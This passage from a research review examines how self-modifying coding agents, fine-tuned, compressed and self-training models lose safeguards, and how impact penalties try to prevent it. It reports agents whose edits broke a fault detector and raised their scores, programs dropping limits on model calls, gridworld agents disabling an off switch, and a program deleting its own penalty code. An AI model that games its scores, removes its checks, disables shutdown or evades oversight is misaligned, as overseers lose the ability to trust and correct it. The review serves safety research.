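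Unlike in the heater case, the lost part here also helped determine the agent's score. A detector lowers the score every time it finds a fault, so an edit that accidentally breaks the detector can raise the score. One such accident in a search through 150 edits is enough to produce the top-scoring agent.

The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one run with three tasks per agent and a model from 2024. No one has reported repeating the second edit from the same parent to see how often the markers disappear.

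### Safeguards the same system added

The Darwin Gödel Machine also acquired safeguards. The first agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it. One descendant gained a tool that replaces a specific piece of text but makes no change if the text is missing or appears more than once, since it might then edit the wrong place. Many later agents inherited this tool. Another descendant's editing tool rejected changes that would leave a file too different from the original. Careless edits make an agent fail its coding tasks, so these checks could raise its score.

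The system protected the ability to edit code more strongly, by testing every new agent for it and discarding those that had lost it. In a comparison run without the archive, each new version that could still edit code replaced the last, and one poor change made later improvements harder. An archive at least preserves older versions, along with any safeguards that later versions have lost.

### Newer systems and unmeasured losses

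In *Hyperagents*, some of the same researchers later made the editing procedure itself editable. Across five runs, median accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 71%. The first agent scored 0 because it could not give answers in the right format. Zhang and colleagues report no lost safeguards. The agents ran in containers without general internet access and could not see the final test questions. The researchers warn that an agent could still game the scores used during training.

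One agent's notes show how it recovered from a bad edit. A change to its reviewing instructions had made it accept 94% of papers, up from 53% in an earlier version, and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. In its next edit, the agent added clear grounds for rejection. It could spot the problem because accuracy was part of the score. Losing a permission check would not change accuracy, and the agent would probably not record the loss in its notes.

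The absence of reported losses is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. *Mendel Gödel Machine* states that its evolved agents had no dedicated safety audit, so inherited security problems may persist. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), which studies how attackers could contaminate self-modifying coding agents through poisoned benchmarks, notes that earlier work on the safety of such agents describes many threats but offers few empirical case studies. It also gives investigators another possible cause to rule out when an agent drops a check, because someone might have planted a task that led the agent to do so.

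Zhang and colleagues did look for lost protection in the permission experiments described earlier, in which language models repeatedly revised programs that check permission. One part of the study used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. After a new kind of permission appeared, the system kept selecting unsafe programs in 22 of 48 histories, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The unsafe programs had earned high scores under the old conditions, and the system still used those scores. When the researchers refreshed the scores, no selected program failed the original set of tests, but 5 of 48 failed tests with new combinations of events, 3 of them by acting without permission.

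The same study provides evidence on how hard it is to restore a lost check. The researchers took 42 programs that had already become unsafe and let the models try to repair them over six rounds. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models revised the current, faulty code, compared with only 1 when they revised the original program, which still had its protection. The difference varied between models, and Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

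One of the failed programs carried out requests to publish after a user had withdrawn consent. It checked the scope and expiry date of the stored consent, which still looked valid, but not whether the user's permissions had changed since. The repair added that check. A missing check like this is hard to notice in the code because the remaining checks look reasonable.

These experiments come closest to isolating an unrecognised safeguard. The models could not have known about a kind of permission that did not yet exist. The unedited originals remained correct under the new conditions, so the revisions must have caused the failures. The studies of Eurisko, the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine have no equivalent control for the safeguards those systems lost. However, the permission programs did not edit themselves.

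Repeated improvement can also make checks better. Cao and colleagues followed three generations of programs that add and remove computers as demand for a service changes. The programs' own checks missed 95% of failures in the first generation, 79% in the second and 64% in the third, even though the improvement process never rewarded better checks.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Reward hacking is the easiest of the three explanations to test for. Researchers can compare the score with a separate measure that the program cannot affect, such as a person's count of the imaginary tool calls in Claude's output. If the score improves and the separate measure does not, the gain is false. This test does not depend on what the program knew, so an edit that counts as reward hacking can also remove a safeguard the program did not recognise, as agent 114's edit may have done.

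Whether a program recognised a safeguard's purpose is harder to establish. The program's stated reason is weak evidence, since "efficiency" and "simplification" are what a model would write in either case. Repeating the same rewrite many times under slightly different conditions would be more informative:

| Change to the experiment | If the program did not recognise the purpose | If it removed the part because of what the part does |
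|---|---|---|
| Explain what the part is for | Removals become rarer | Removals continue or become more common |
| Add a harmless part with the same warning | It removes both parts about equally often | It removes the protective part more often |
| Set a limit so high that it never applies | It still removes the limit about as often | Removals become rarer |

For the Self-Taught Optimizer, the comparison in the last row could be between a limit of ten calls to the model and a limit of a million. A program that is only tidying its code has the same reason to delete either limit, but one that is trying to make more calls gains nothing by deleting the larger one.

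Cao and colleagues made the change in the first row by explaining the purpose of checks to Codex, though they studied how agents write checks, not how they delete them. They left the rule for raising an alarm unchanged. All 16 programs that Codex then wrote for the video game Seaquest checked that rescues were still happening within a certain time, which none of the earlier programs did. Without these new checks, the programs would have missed 70% of failures instead of 6%. This result went against the researchers' prediction that the explanation would not solve the problem.

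A negative result, like the one for the open-weight models in that study, would be harder to interpret. A model that kept deleting a safeguard after reading what the safeguard was for might be working against it, or might have failed to connect the explanation with the code.

Studying rare removals also requires large samples. If a model switches off a sandbox in 0.42% of rewrites, researchers need about 11,000 rewrites with an explanation and as many without one to have an 80% chance of detecting that the explanation halves the rate. That is feasible for single edits to a short program like the improver. It would take much longer for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. Researchers could save time by restarting many times from the parent of an agent that lost a safeguard and repeating only that edit.

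## Safety behaviour lost when a model is retrained or compressed

The self-rewriting coding agents described so far did not change the weights of their language models. Other systems retrain the model itself, and no one can check its safeguards by comparing lines of code before and after. A trained habit of refusing harmful requests depends on weights that also help the model write code and answer ordinary questions, and nothing marks any of these weights as protective.

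Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, write one step of training as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η·∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is all the weights, L is the score, ∇L is the direction of change in the weights that raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. If L measures only mathematics, a step that weakens refusals can raise the score just as much as one that leaves them intact.

Unlike the heater's age check, a trained behaviour can fade even if it never lowers the score, because training can adjust nearly all the weights at once.

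### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows the same effect in a Llama 2 and a Mistral model after training on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. Such studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

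Very little training can undo a model's refusal of harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had refused almost every such request. After training on 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A common explanation had been that a few unusual examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones and a random selection. All three did comparable damage, so filtering out the most conflicting examples would not have prevented it.

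Retraining can improve a model's behaviour as well as worsen it. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics and programming and measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, changed the results by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Of 60 results, 28 improved and 30 got worse, with the largest changes mostly in safety and controllability. This looks more like random disturbance than steady pressure against safeguards. But a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has little room to improve, so disturbing that behaviour will mostly weaken it.

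### Compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight less precisely, often in 4 bits instead of 16. Some pruning methods remove the smallest weights. Others run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter. If the sample contains no harmful requests, these methods may rate the weights that matter mainly for refusing such requests as unimportant, just as the tool that removed unused lines from the heater program classed `refuse()` as unused.

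A model's accuracy can fall only slightly even when many of its answers change. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization flipped 5–13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 45 answers in 1,000 become wrong and 35 become right, for instance, 80 have changed but accuracy has fallen by only one point. The paper also cites a study in which up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased.

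Researchers measure safety by giving the original and compressed models the same harmful requests and comparing the answers. They often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, as *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. This search cannot tell a harmful answer from nonsense, which heavily pruned models sometimes produce.

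*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, and counts coherent refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent output separately. Refusal deteriorated sharply when the share of weights pruned rose from 30% to 50%. Quantization to 4 bits preserved refusal better, with coherent refusals in 33.9% of cases and incoherent output in 1.9%.

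*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) describes a model that refused to write a phishing message at full precision but wrote one after 4-bit quantization, with no retraining. It also reports serious losses from pruning only 10% or 20% of the weights, though the damage varied between models. One example can't establish how often quantization causes such failures, but together the results suggest that developers need to test each compressed model separately.

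### Models that train on their own output

In a self-training system, the model helps produce its own training examples. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. One case was Absolute Zero, in which a single model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them. The system checks solutions by running the code, and reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely. No step measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

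Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and the safe rate is the share of answers that an automated judge labels as safe. The mathematics scores come from the developers of Absolute Zero.

| Starting model | Safe rate, HarmBench | Safe rate, SALAD-Bench | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | 64.8% → 74.4% |
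| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

Chance could explain the smallest drop on HarmBench, which has only 400 requests, but could not plausibly explain the drops on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. The largest change came when the researchers asked the Coder models for malicious software. The 7B model refused about 50 of 160 such requests before self-training and 1 afterwards.

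Shao and colleagues examined the tasks and solutions that one model had generated as training data and found ordinary programming with no harmful content, so the data were not an obvious cause of the decline in safety. When they fine-tuned the original model directly on the correct solutions, its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that pressure to do well on the task may be a main cause. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but it does not isolate the effect of pressure, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

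SEAgent learns to operate desktop software by practising tasks chosen in response to its earlier failures. After this practice, the share of 140 risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because an agent that can barely use a program will also fail at harmful tasks. But SEAgent also became more likely to intend unsafe actions, according to an automated judge, and it carried out some instructions that the earlier version explicitly refused.

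Two of the Absolute Zero models were base models, which developers release before the final training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished product. Liu and colleagues started with three small instruction-tuned models and trained each for 500 steps. These are their results for a method in which models practise on mathematics problems they have generated:

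| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced a similar decline, and much of the loss came in the first 200 steps. After self-training, the models refused on average fewer than three-quarters of the 520 test requests, all of which were harmful.

### Experience stored in memory

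An agent can also learn without changing its weights, by saving notes about past tasks and reading them before new ones. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder 480B strategies it had extracted from 50 software problems. The share of those problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. However, it refused only 54.4% of requests for malicious software, down from 99.4%, and successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining 25% of answers counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks.

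Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern in seven models whose memories contained only harmless tasks. On a test of harmful web requests, the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37% to 51%. A longer prompt might have distracted the model from its safety training, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The rate was then 38%, which suggests that the content of the memories caused the rise. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17% without memories, 22% with them and 17% with the extra instructions.

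Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the failures to notes that describe how to complete tasks but never when to decline them. In some cases, however, the notes only helped an agent format its commands correctly, which accounted for 39% of Claude's new failures on household tasks. The earlier agent had seemed safe partly because it could not carry out those requests.

*SEABench* (2026) reports safety failures in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) by self-evolving agents and 833 of 3,435 (24%) by unchanged ones. The benchmark searches for situations where learning causes trouble, so these figures do not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

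### When reinforcement learning preserves safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that improving a model's performance need not make it less safe. They studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Across five sets of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after this training, but rose by about 25 points after supervised fine-tuning.

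Their explanation is that this kind of training mostly changes how often a model uses the approaches it already has. Suppose a model uses two approaches equally often, and each gives safe answers 80% of the time. Training that favours the more successful approach leaves the safe rate at 80%. If instead the more successful approach is safe 70% of the time and the other 90%, the safe rate also starts at 80% but falls to 74% once the model uses the more successful approach for four answers in five. Cho and colleagues prove that average safety stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent, and give an upper limit on the change if they are dependent.

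Some models became less safe after reinforcement learning, even though the average rate of harmful answers fell. A mathematics model lowered the average by improving from 62.6% to 38.0% on the largest set of requests. On the same set, an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion weights got worse, from 9.9% to 15.7%, although it changed little on the four smaller sets. Two models built from the same starting point with supervised training reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore did much less damage than supervised training, but it could still make a model less safe.

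Elcock and colleagues also found smaller changes with reinforcement learning, averaging 1.53 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the losses of about 25 points measured by Liu and colleagues, who also used reinforcement learning. The difference may be due to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which does not appear in the training formulas that Liu and colleagues give. Another possible reason is that Cho and colleagues stopped training early. None of these studies varied the penalty and the length of self-training together, which would help explain the difference.

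### Why refusals are fragile

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including that safety training mainly affects the first words of an answer. A language model writes one token at a time and continues from what it has already written, so an opening such as "I can't help" usually leads to a refusal. A small change in the probability of that opening can change the whole answer. Guo and colleagues found some support for this. When they started a fine-tuned model's answers with a refusal-like opening, the attack success rate fell by 50% without any change to the weights.

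Another proposed cause is that refusals depend on a small part of the network. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's answers were to small changes in its weights. Among the 64 most important directions of change in each part of the network, the strongest accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals to changes in one component of the last layer rose 11-fold. The middle layers still produced a signal to refuse, but a stronger signal to comply outweighed it at the end of the network.

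The study of compressed vision-language models found evidence against this explanation. When the researchers disabled 30 components that had seemed critical for safety in a heavily pruned model, the rate of coherent refusals was 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.6% after they disabled random components. Refusal may depend on a few components in some models and on many in others, or the researchers may have divided the network in a way that missed the relevant part.

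*Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network learning a new skill loses an old one because the new examples never exercise it. "Forgetting" may overstate the damage, because Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) warn of a worse outcome, in which a system optimised for a narrow score could lose the internal features it needs to represent ideas such as harm or consent, so that later corrections would no longer generalise. The experiments with 100 examples show no such loss, but they are far shorter than a long run of self-training.

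### Remedies tested

One remedy is to retrain the model on safety examples afterwards. Shao and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of answers to teach a self-trained model to prefer safe ones. Its safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. The gain of 13 answers out of 400 could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, report a quick recovery, which suggests that safety examples work better on some kinds of damage than on others.

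Shao and colleagues instructed agents with memories to treat past experience as reference material and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and it still solved 60% of its software problems. Zhao and colleagues let agents store examples of refusals alongside completed tasks. This reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

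Liu and colleagues tried to preserve refusals by subtracting a penalty from the score whenever training changed the internal features that contributed most to them, less than 2% of the total. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models improved at mathematics about as much as without the penalty. The evidence needs an independent check because the paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, while its own comparison shows only about 90% refusals at 0.5. The method also protects only the features researchers have identified, and those chosen for their role in refusals may contribute nothing to other safety behaviour, such as an agent's caution about deleting files.

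Guo and colleagues tested two general methods, one that trains only a small set of added weights and one that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes. Both reduced the damage from fine-tuning on small amounts of data, but offered less protection as the amount grew.

A broader remedy penalises the model for answering differently from the original model. Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning of two models. As they increased its weight from 0 to 0.5, the average change in behaviour fell from 4.68 to 2.29 points. Because the penalty applies to every departure from the original model, developers do not have to list the safeguards they want to keep, but it also reverses some accidental improvements.

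## Penalties for side effects

The penalty that Elcock and colleagues put on departures from the original model's answers resembles a method from research on side effects, which are changes an AI causes that its task did not require. An impact penalty subtracts a measure of change from the score:

total = score − weight × change from a baseline

The baseline is the situation used for comparison, such as the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing. Penalizing departures from it would spare designers from having to list everything they want to protect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same idea in their proposal to hold every unmentioned attribute constant. A heater program that lost points for unnecessary change might keep its age check even if nobody had told it about disconnected sensors.

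### A world that barely notices the AI

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an early version in the blog post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. In his thought experiment, an AI writes the code for a second AI, whose job is to build a paperclip inside a sealed box. A random event decides, with equal chances, whether the second AI receives the code, and a bomb later destroys everything in the box. The penalty adds up the following difference over all possible futures:

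|P(future if the code arrives) − P(future if it does not)|

If the arrival of the code makes no difference to what anyone should expect after the explosion, the penalty is zero.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) developed this into a general formula, U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. They put an upper limit on u so that the AI cannot justify an enormous impact by an ever larger gain. Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to switch the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire that has a tiny chance of failing.

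One of their measures of impact describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these variables, then

R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V if on) − P(V if off)|

Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The penalty is much better suited to their main worry, an AI that takes over the world to make paperclips, than to the heater. Deleting the age check would not affect a variable such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Even a house fire would barely change the variables unless one of them described that house.

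The weight is also hard to set. A designer could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million steps with no action, the next step might skip the safe range and allow dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe range, since even the news that the AI had done something could change economic policy or the development of later AIs. *Low-impact agency*, a review of such proposals by Naiff and Goel (2023), still described a formal definition of low impact as elusive.

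### Three baselines and how they fail

Later researchers tested impact penalties in gridworlds, simple simulated grids where an agent moves between squares. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) separated the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure change from it, and showed that a poor choice of either can cause new problems.

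| Baseline | The agent compares the present with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that are none of its business |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | It overlooks delayed harm, and harm that inaction would also cause |

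In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent's only task is to reach a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. When the penalties measured change from that state, two of the three in the study led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone.

In another example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a continuing side effect. Several agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

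The stepwise baseline avoids both failures because it penalises each action once, when the agent takes it. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the break goes unpenalised because the baseline already includes the vase on the belt. To catch this, the penalty has to simulate and compare the futures that would follow from the action and from inaction. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that doing nothing can be harmful. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty based on inaction would not penalise the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

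For a rewrite, doing nothing clearly means that the current version of the program keeps running. This makes the stepwise baseline easier to define for the heater program than for a car.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues found that if an agent is penalised according to how hard it would be to return to the baseline, small irreversible changes receive the same penalty as large ones. An agent that has broken one vase can never return to the baseline, so it already receives the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred more does not increase it.

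Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many other situations the agent has made harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the present state and s′ is the baseline. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x, and is multiplied by a constant factor (0.99 in some of the experiments) for each step needed to get there. The "max" means that the penalty counts only states that are harder to reach from s than from s′.

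In a third gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it can never be moved out again, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The simple measure gave both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route. Relative reachability gave the corner push a higher penalty, because that push made every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, and the agent took the longer route.

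Calculating the penalty exactly requires working out how reachable each state is from every other state, which is impractical outside very small environments. The researchers also gave their agents a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers give the agent its task and a list of other goals, called auxiliary goals. The agent does not pursue these, but pays for any change in how well it could. In the version that averages over n goals, an action a in state s earns

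R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.

Damage usually interferes with many goals at once. Spilling paint in a factory hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine hampers every goal that needs it. If the agent preserves its ability to achieve many different goals, it may well preserve its ability to do what the designers really wanted, even if that goal is not on the list.

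Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues show why this matters in a gridworld where the agent will shut down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. An agent that stays on can achieve more, so a penalty for losses alone does not apply to disabling the switch, and agents with that penalty disabled it. When the penalty also covered gains, and the agent simulated several steps ahead, it left the switch alone. This matters for safeguards that restrict a program, such as the limits on model calls that GPT-4 dropped from its improver, because removing them only increases what the program can do. Some later work still penalises only losses, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025).

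Penalising gains in ability is awkward in a self-modifying program, whose purpose is to become more capable. Suppose a harmless rewrite raises the score by 2 and raises the program's ability to achieve each of its auxiliary goals from 10 to 13. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 3, which exceeds the gain in score, so the program rejects the improvement.

### The heater's age check under AUP

Suppose the heater program has two auxiliary goals, keeping the temperature safe and processing commands, and a weight of 1. It is considering the rewrite that deletes the age check, which would raise its score by 2. These are invented numbers for its ability to achieve each goal:

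```
                          with check   without   change
keep temperature safe         10          4        6
process commands              10         10.5      0.5

penalty = (6 + 0.5) / 2 = 3.25
total   = 2 − 3.25      = −1.25
```

The total is negative, so the program rejects the deletion. If the weight were below about 0.62, the program would accept it.

If the designers leave the temperature goal off the list, the penalty is only 0.5. The total is then 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the program accepts the deletion. Neither the score nor the penalty accounts for the protection against old readings.

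Adding the goal to the list may not be enough. The program predicts the fall from 10 to 4 only if its model of the world includes sensors that lose their connection. If the model always treats the latest reading as the temperature of the room, the program will predict that the shorter version keeps the room just as safe. The temperature goal then contributes a change of zero, which lowers the average to 0.25 and raises the total to 1.75, so adding the right goal makes the deletion look slightly better.

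A long list of goals can also dilute the loss, because the changes are averaged. If the list contains the temperature goal and nine others that each change by 0.5, the average change is 1.05. The total is then 0.95, so the program accepts the deletion even though it correctly predicted the loss of safety.

The stepwise baseline also penalises restoring the check once it has gone. Restoring it would lower the score by 2 and change the two abilities by the same amounts as before, which adds a penalty of 3.25, so the total would be −2 − 3.25 = −5.25. Comparing every version with the original program would fix this, since restoring the check would lower the score by 2 but remove a penalty of 3.25. But that is the starting-state baseline, which would keep penalising the program for every improvement it had made since the start.

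### Whether random goals can register the loss

Defenders of AUP answer the problem of the missing goal by arguing that a large set of random goals might reflect the loss without anyone naming it, because a damaging action affects so many of them. The 2019 gridworld experiments support this. Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward. In the gridworld with the box, as few as five such goals stopped the agent from pushing it into the corner. If the abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, protecting the box would have taken an enormous number of random goals.

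"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compares seven agents in five gridworlds involving a box, a person in the way, an off switch, a vase, and a pallet moving towards a person who should receive it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the stepwise baseline and simulation of later steps gave the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability did so in three, and an agent without a penalty in two. The researchers expect that relative reachability would also pass all five if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains in reachability, so the comparison tests those choices more than the use of random goals.

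These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but its score ignores fragile green patterns that it may destroy in the process. The benchmark measures side effects by how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

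In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The results below compare AUP with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
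| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

AUP reduced side effects in every task, usually with little or no loss of performance, but between a quarter and three-quarters of the damage remained. That reduction would be useful for broken vases, but it doesn't carry over to the heater's check, because a program either deletes the check or keeps it.

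The auxiliary goal was also less random than the reply requires. The researchers first let the agent wander through its environments and collect 100,000 views of them. They then trained a neural network to compress each view into a single number, which they used as the reward for the auxiliary goal. When they used a random combination of the pixels instead, side effects fell by 48% in the task where new cells appeared, but only slightly in the other three.

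The agent performed worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. One possible reason is that the agent must learn to estimate its ability to achieve each goal, and bad estimates make the penalty less meaningful. The agent's behaviour was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared. Raising the weight's final value from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

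A more basic limit is that random goals can only detect changes in what the agent represents. In the gridworld, the designers did not need to say that the box mattered because the random rewards applied to states that already included its position. SafeLife's green cells were likewise visible to the agent. If a heater program's states consist only of the latest reading, the target and the heater's setting, even a million random goals over those states could not distinguish a fresh reading from an old one. If the states also included the room's true temperature, a few random goals might be enough to do so.

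The reply therefore works if a program represents the room's temperature but does not know that people care about it, and fails if the program does not represent the temperature at all. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary goals do not reflect, and they had not yet tested AUP in environments that the agent can only partly observe. A program that controls a heater with a disconnected sensor operates in such an environment.

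### Harm that comes late and rarely

Most of these penalties measure change in the world soon after an action, so they can miss the deletion of a check, which changes nothing outside the program on the day it happens. If the deleted check guards against a disconnected sensor, for example, the room stays at the same temperature until a sensor disconnects.

AUP can in principle detect such a loss, because its Q-values include future rewards. How much they count depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the temperature goal earns 1 point per command until the controller first acts on an old reading, and nothing after that. Its value is

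```
with the check:     1 / (1 − γ)
without the check:  1 / (1 − 0.9999·γ)
```

In the 2019 gridworlds, γ was 0.996. With that γ, the value falls from 250 to about 244. On the earlier scale, it falls from 10 to 9.76 instead of to 4. The penalty is about 0.37, so the total is 1.63 and the program accepts the deletion. For the value to fall from 10 to 4, γ would have to be about 0.99993. Turner and colleagues found that performance in the gridworld with the box declined as γ increased from 0.996 towards 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

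Simulating the future step by step has the same problem. The 2019 agents looked nine steps ahead, and the chance that nine heater commands include an old reading is about 0.09%. Krakovna and colleagues give a formula that covers all later steps, but it needs a simulator in which sensors can disconnect.

The penalty may also be tiny because a deletion looks reversible. AUP values each auxiliary goal as if the agent would switch to pursuing it from the next step. A program that can delete a check can often write it back. If it could do so in one step, then by Turner and colleagues' proof the temperature goal's value could change by at most 1 point out of 250 when γ is 0.996. A small penalty is reasonable for moving a crate that the agent can push back into place. But the heater program will not switch to the temperature goal, so it has no reason to restore the check. The fall from 10 to 4 in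 the worked example assumes that the program cannot restore the check and looks thousands of commands ahead.

### A penalty the program can rewrite

The code that calculates an impact penalty may be among the parts a self-modifying program can change. Armstrong's first proposal avoided this difficulty by assuming that the AI could not directly alter its goal, its penalty or the module that estimates probabilities. A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* pointed out that the AI could otherwise change the module to give every event a probability of zero. The difference between any two futures would then be zero, and so would the penalty, whatever the AI did.

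At the end of their paper, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to have low impact too, which is a form of Omohundro's argument that systems protect their goals, but they do not find this fully reassuring. If the designers define the penalty as the output of a particular component, the AI can satisfy the definition while changing the component. Even a change to how the AI prepares data for its probability estimates could alter what the penalty measures.

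A self-modifying program can delete the code for its penalty just as it can delete the age check. The code takes computing time, and the task score does not reward it. In the SafeLife experiments, each AUP run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 hours without the penalty. A heater program might drop the temperature goal from the list to make evaluation faster, because that goal has hardly changed in hundreds of rewrites. Dropping it does not affect the room, so the penalty for that rewrite is close to zero. The next proposal to delete the age check would then score 1.5 instead of −1.25. Designers can prevent this only by keeping the penalty where the program cannot edit it.

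### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent studies show that language-model agents often cause side effects while completing their tasks. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests and tested each result separately for success and for one particular harm. In one example, a script had to merge one file into another without adding the same text twice, and the agent avoided the duplication by emptying the first file. Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. The researchers had selected tasks on which other agents had already caused harm, so the rate of harm in everyday work is probably much lower.

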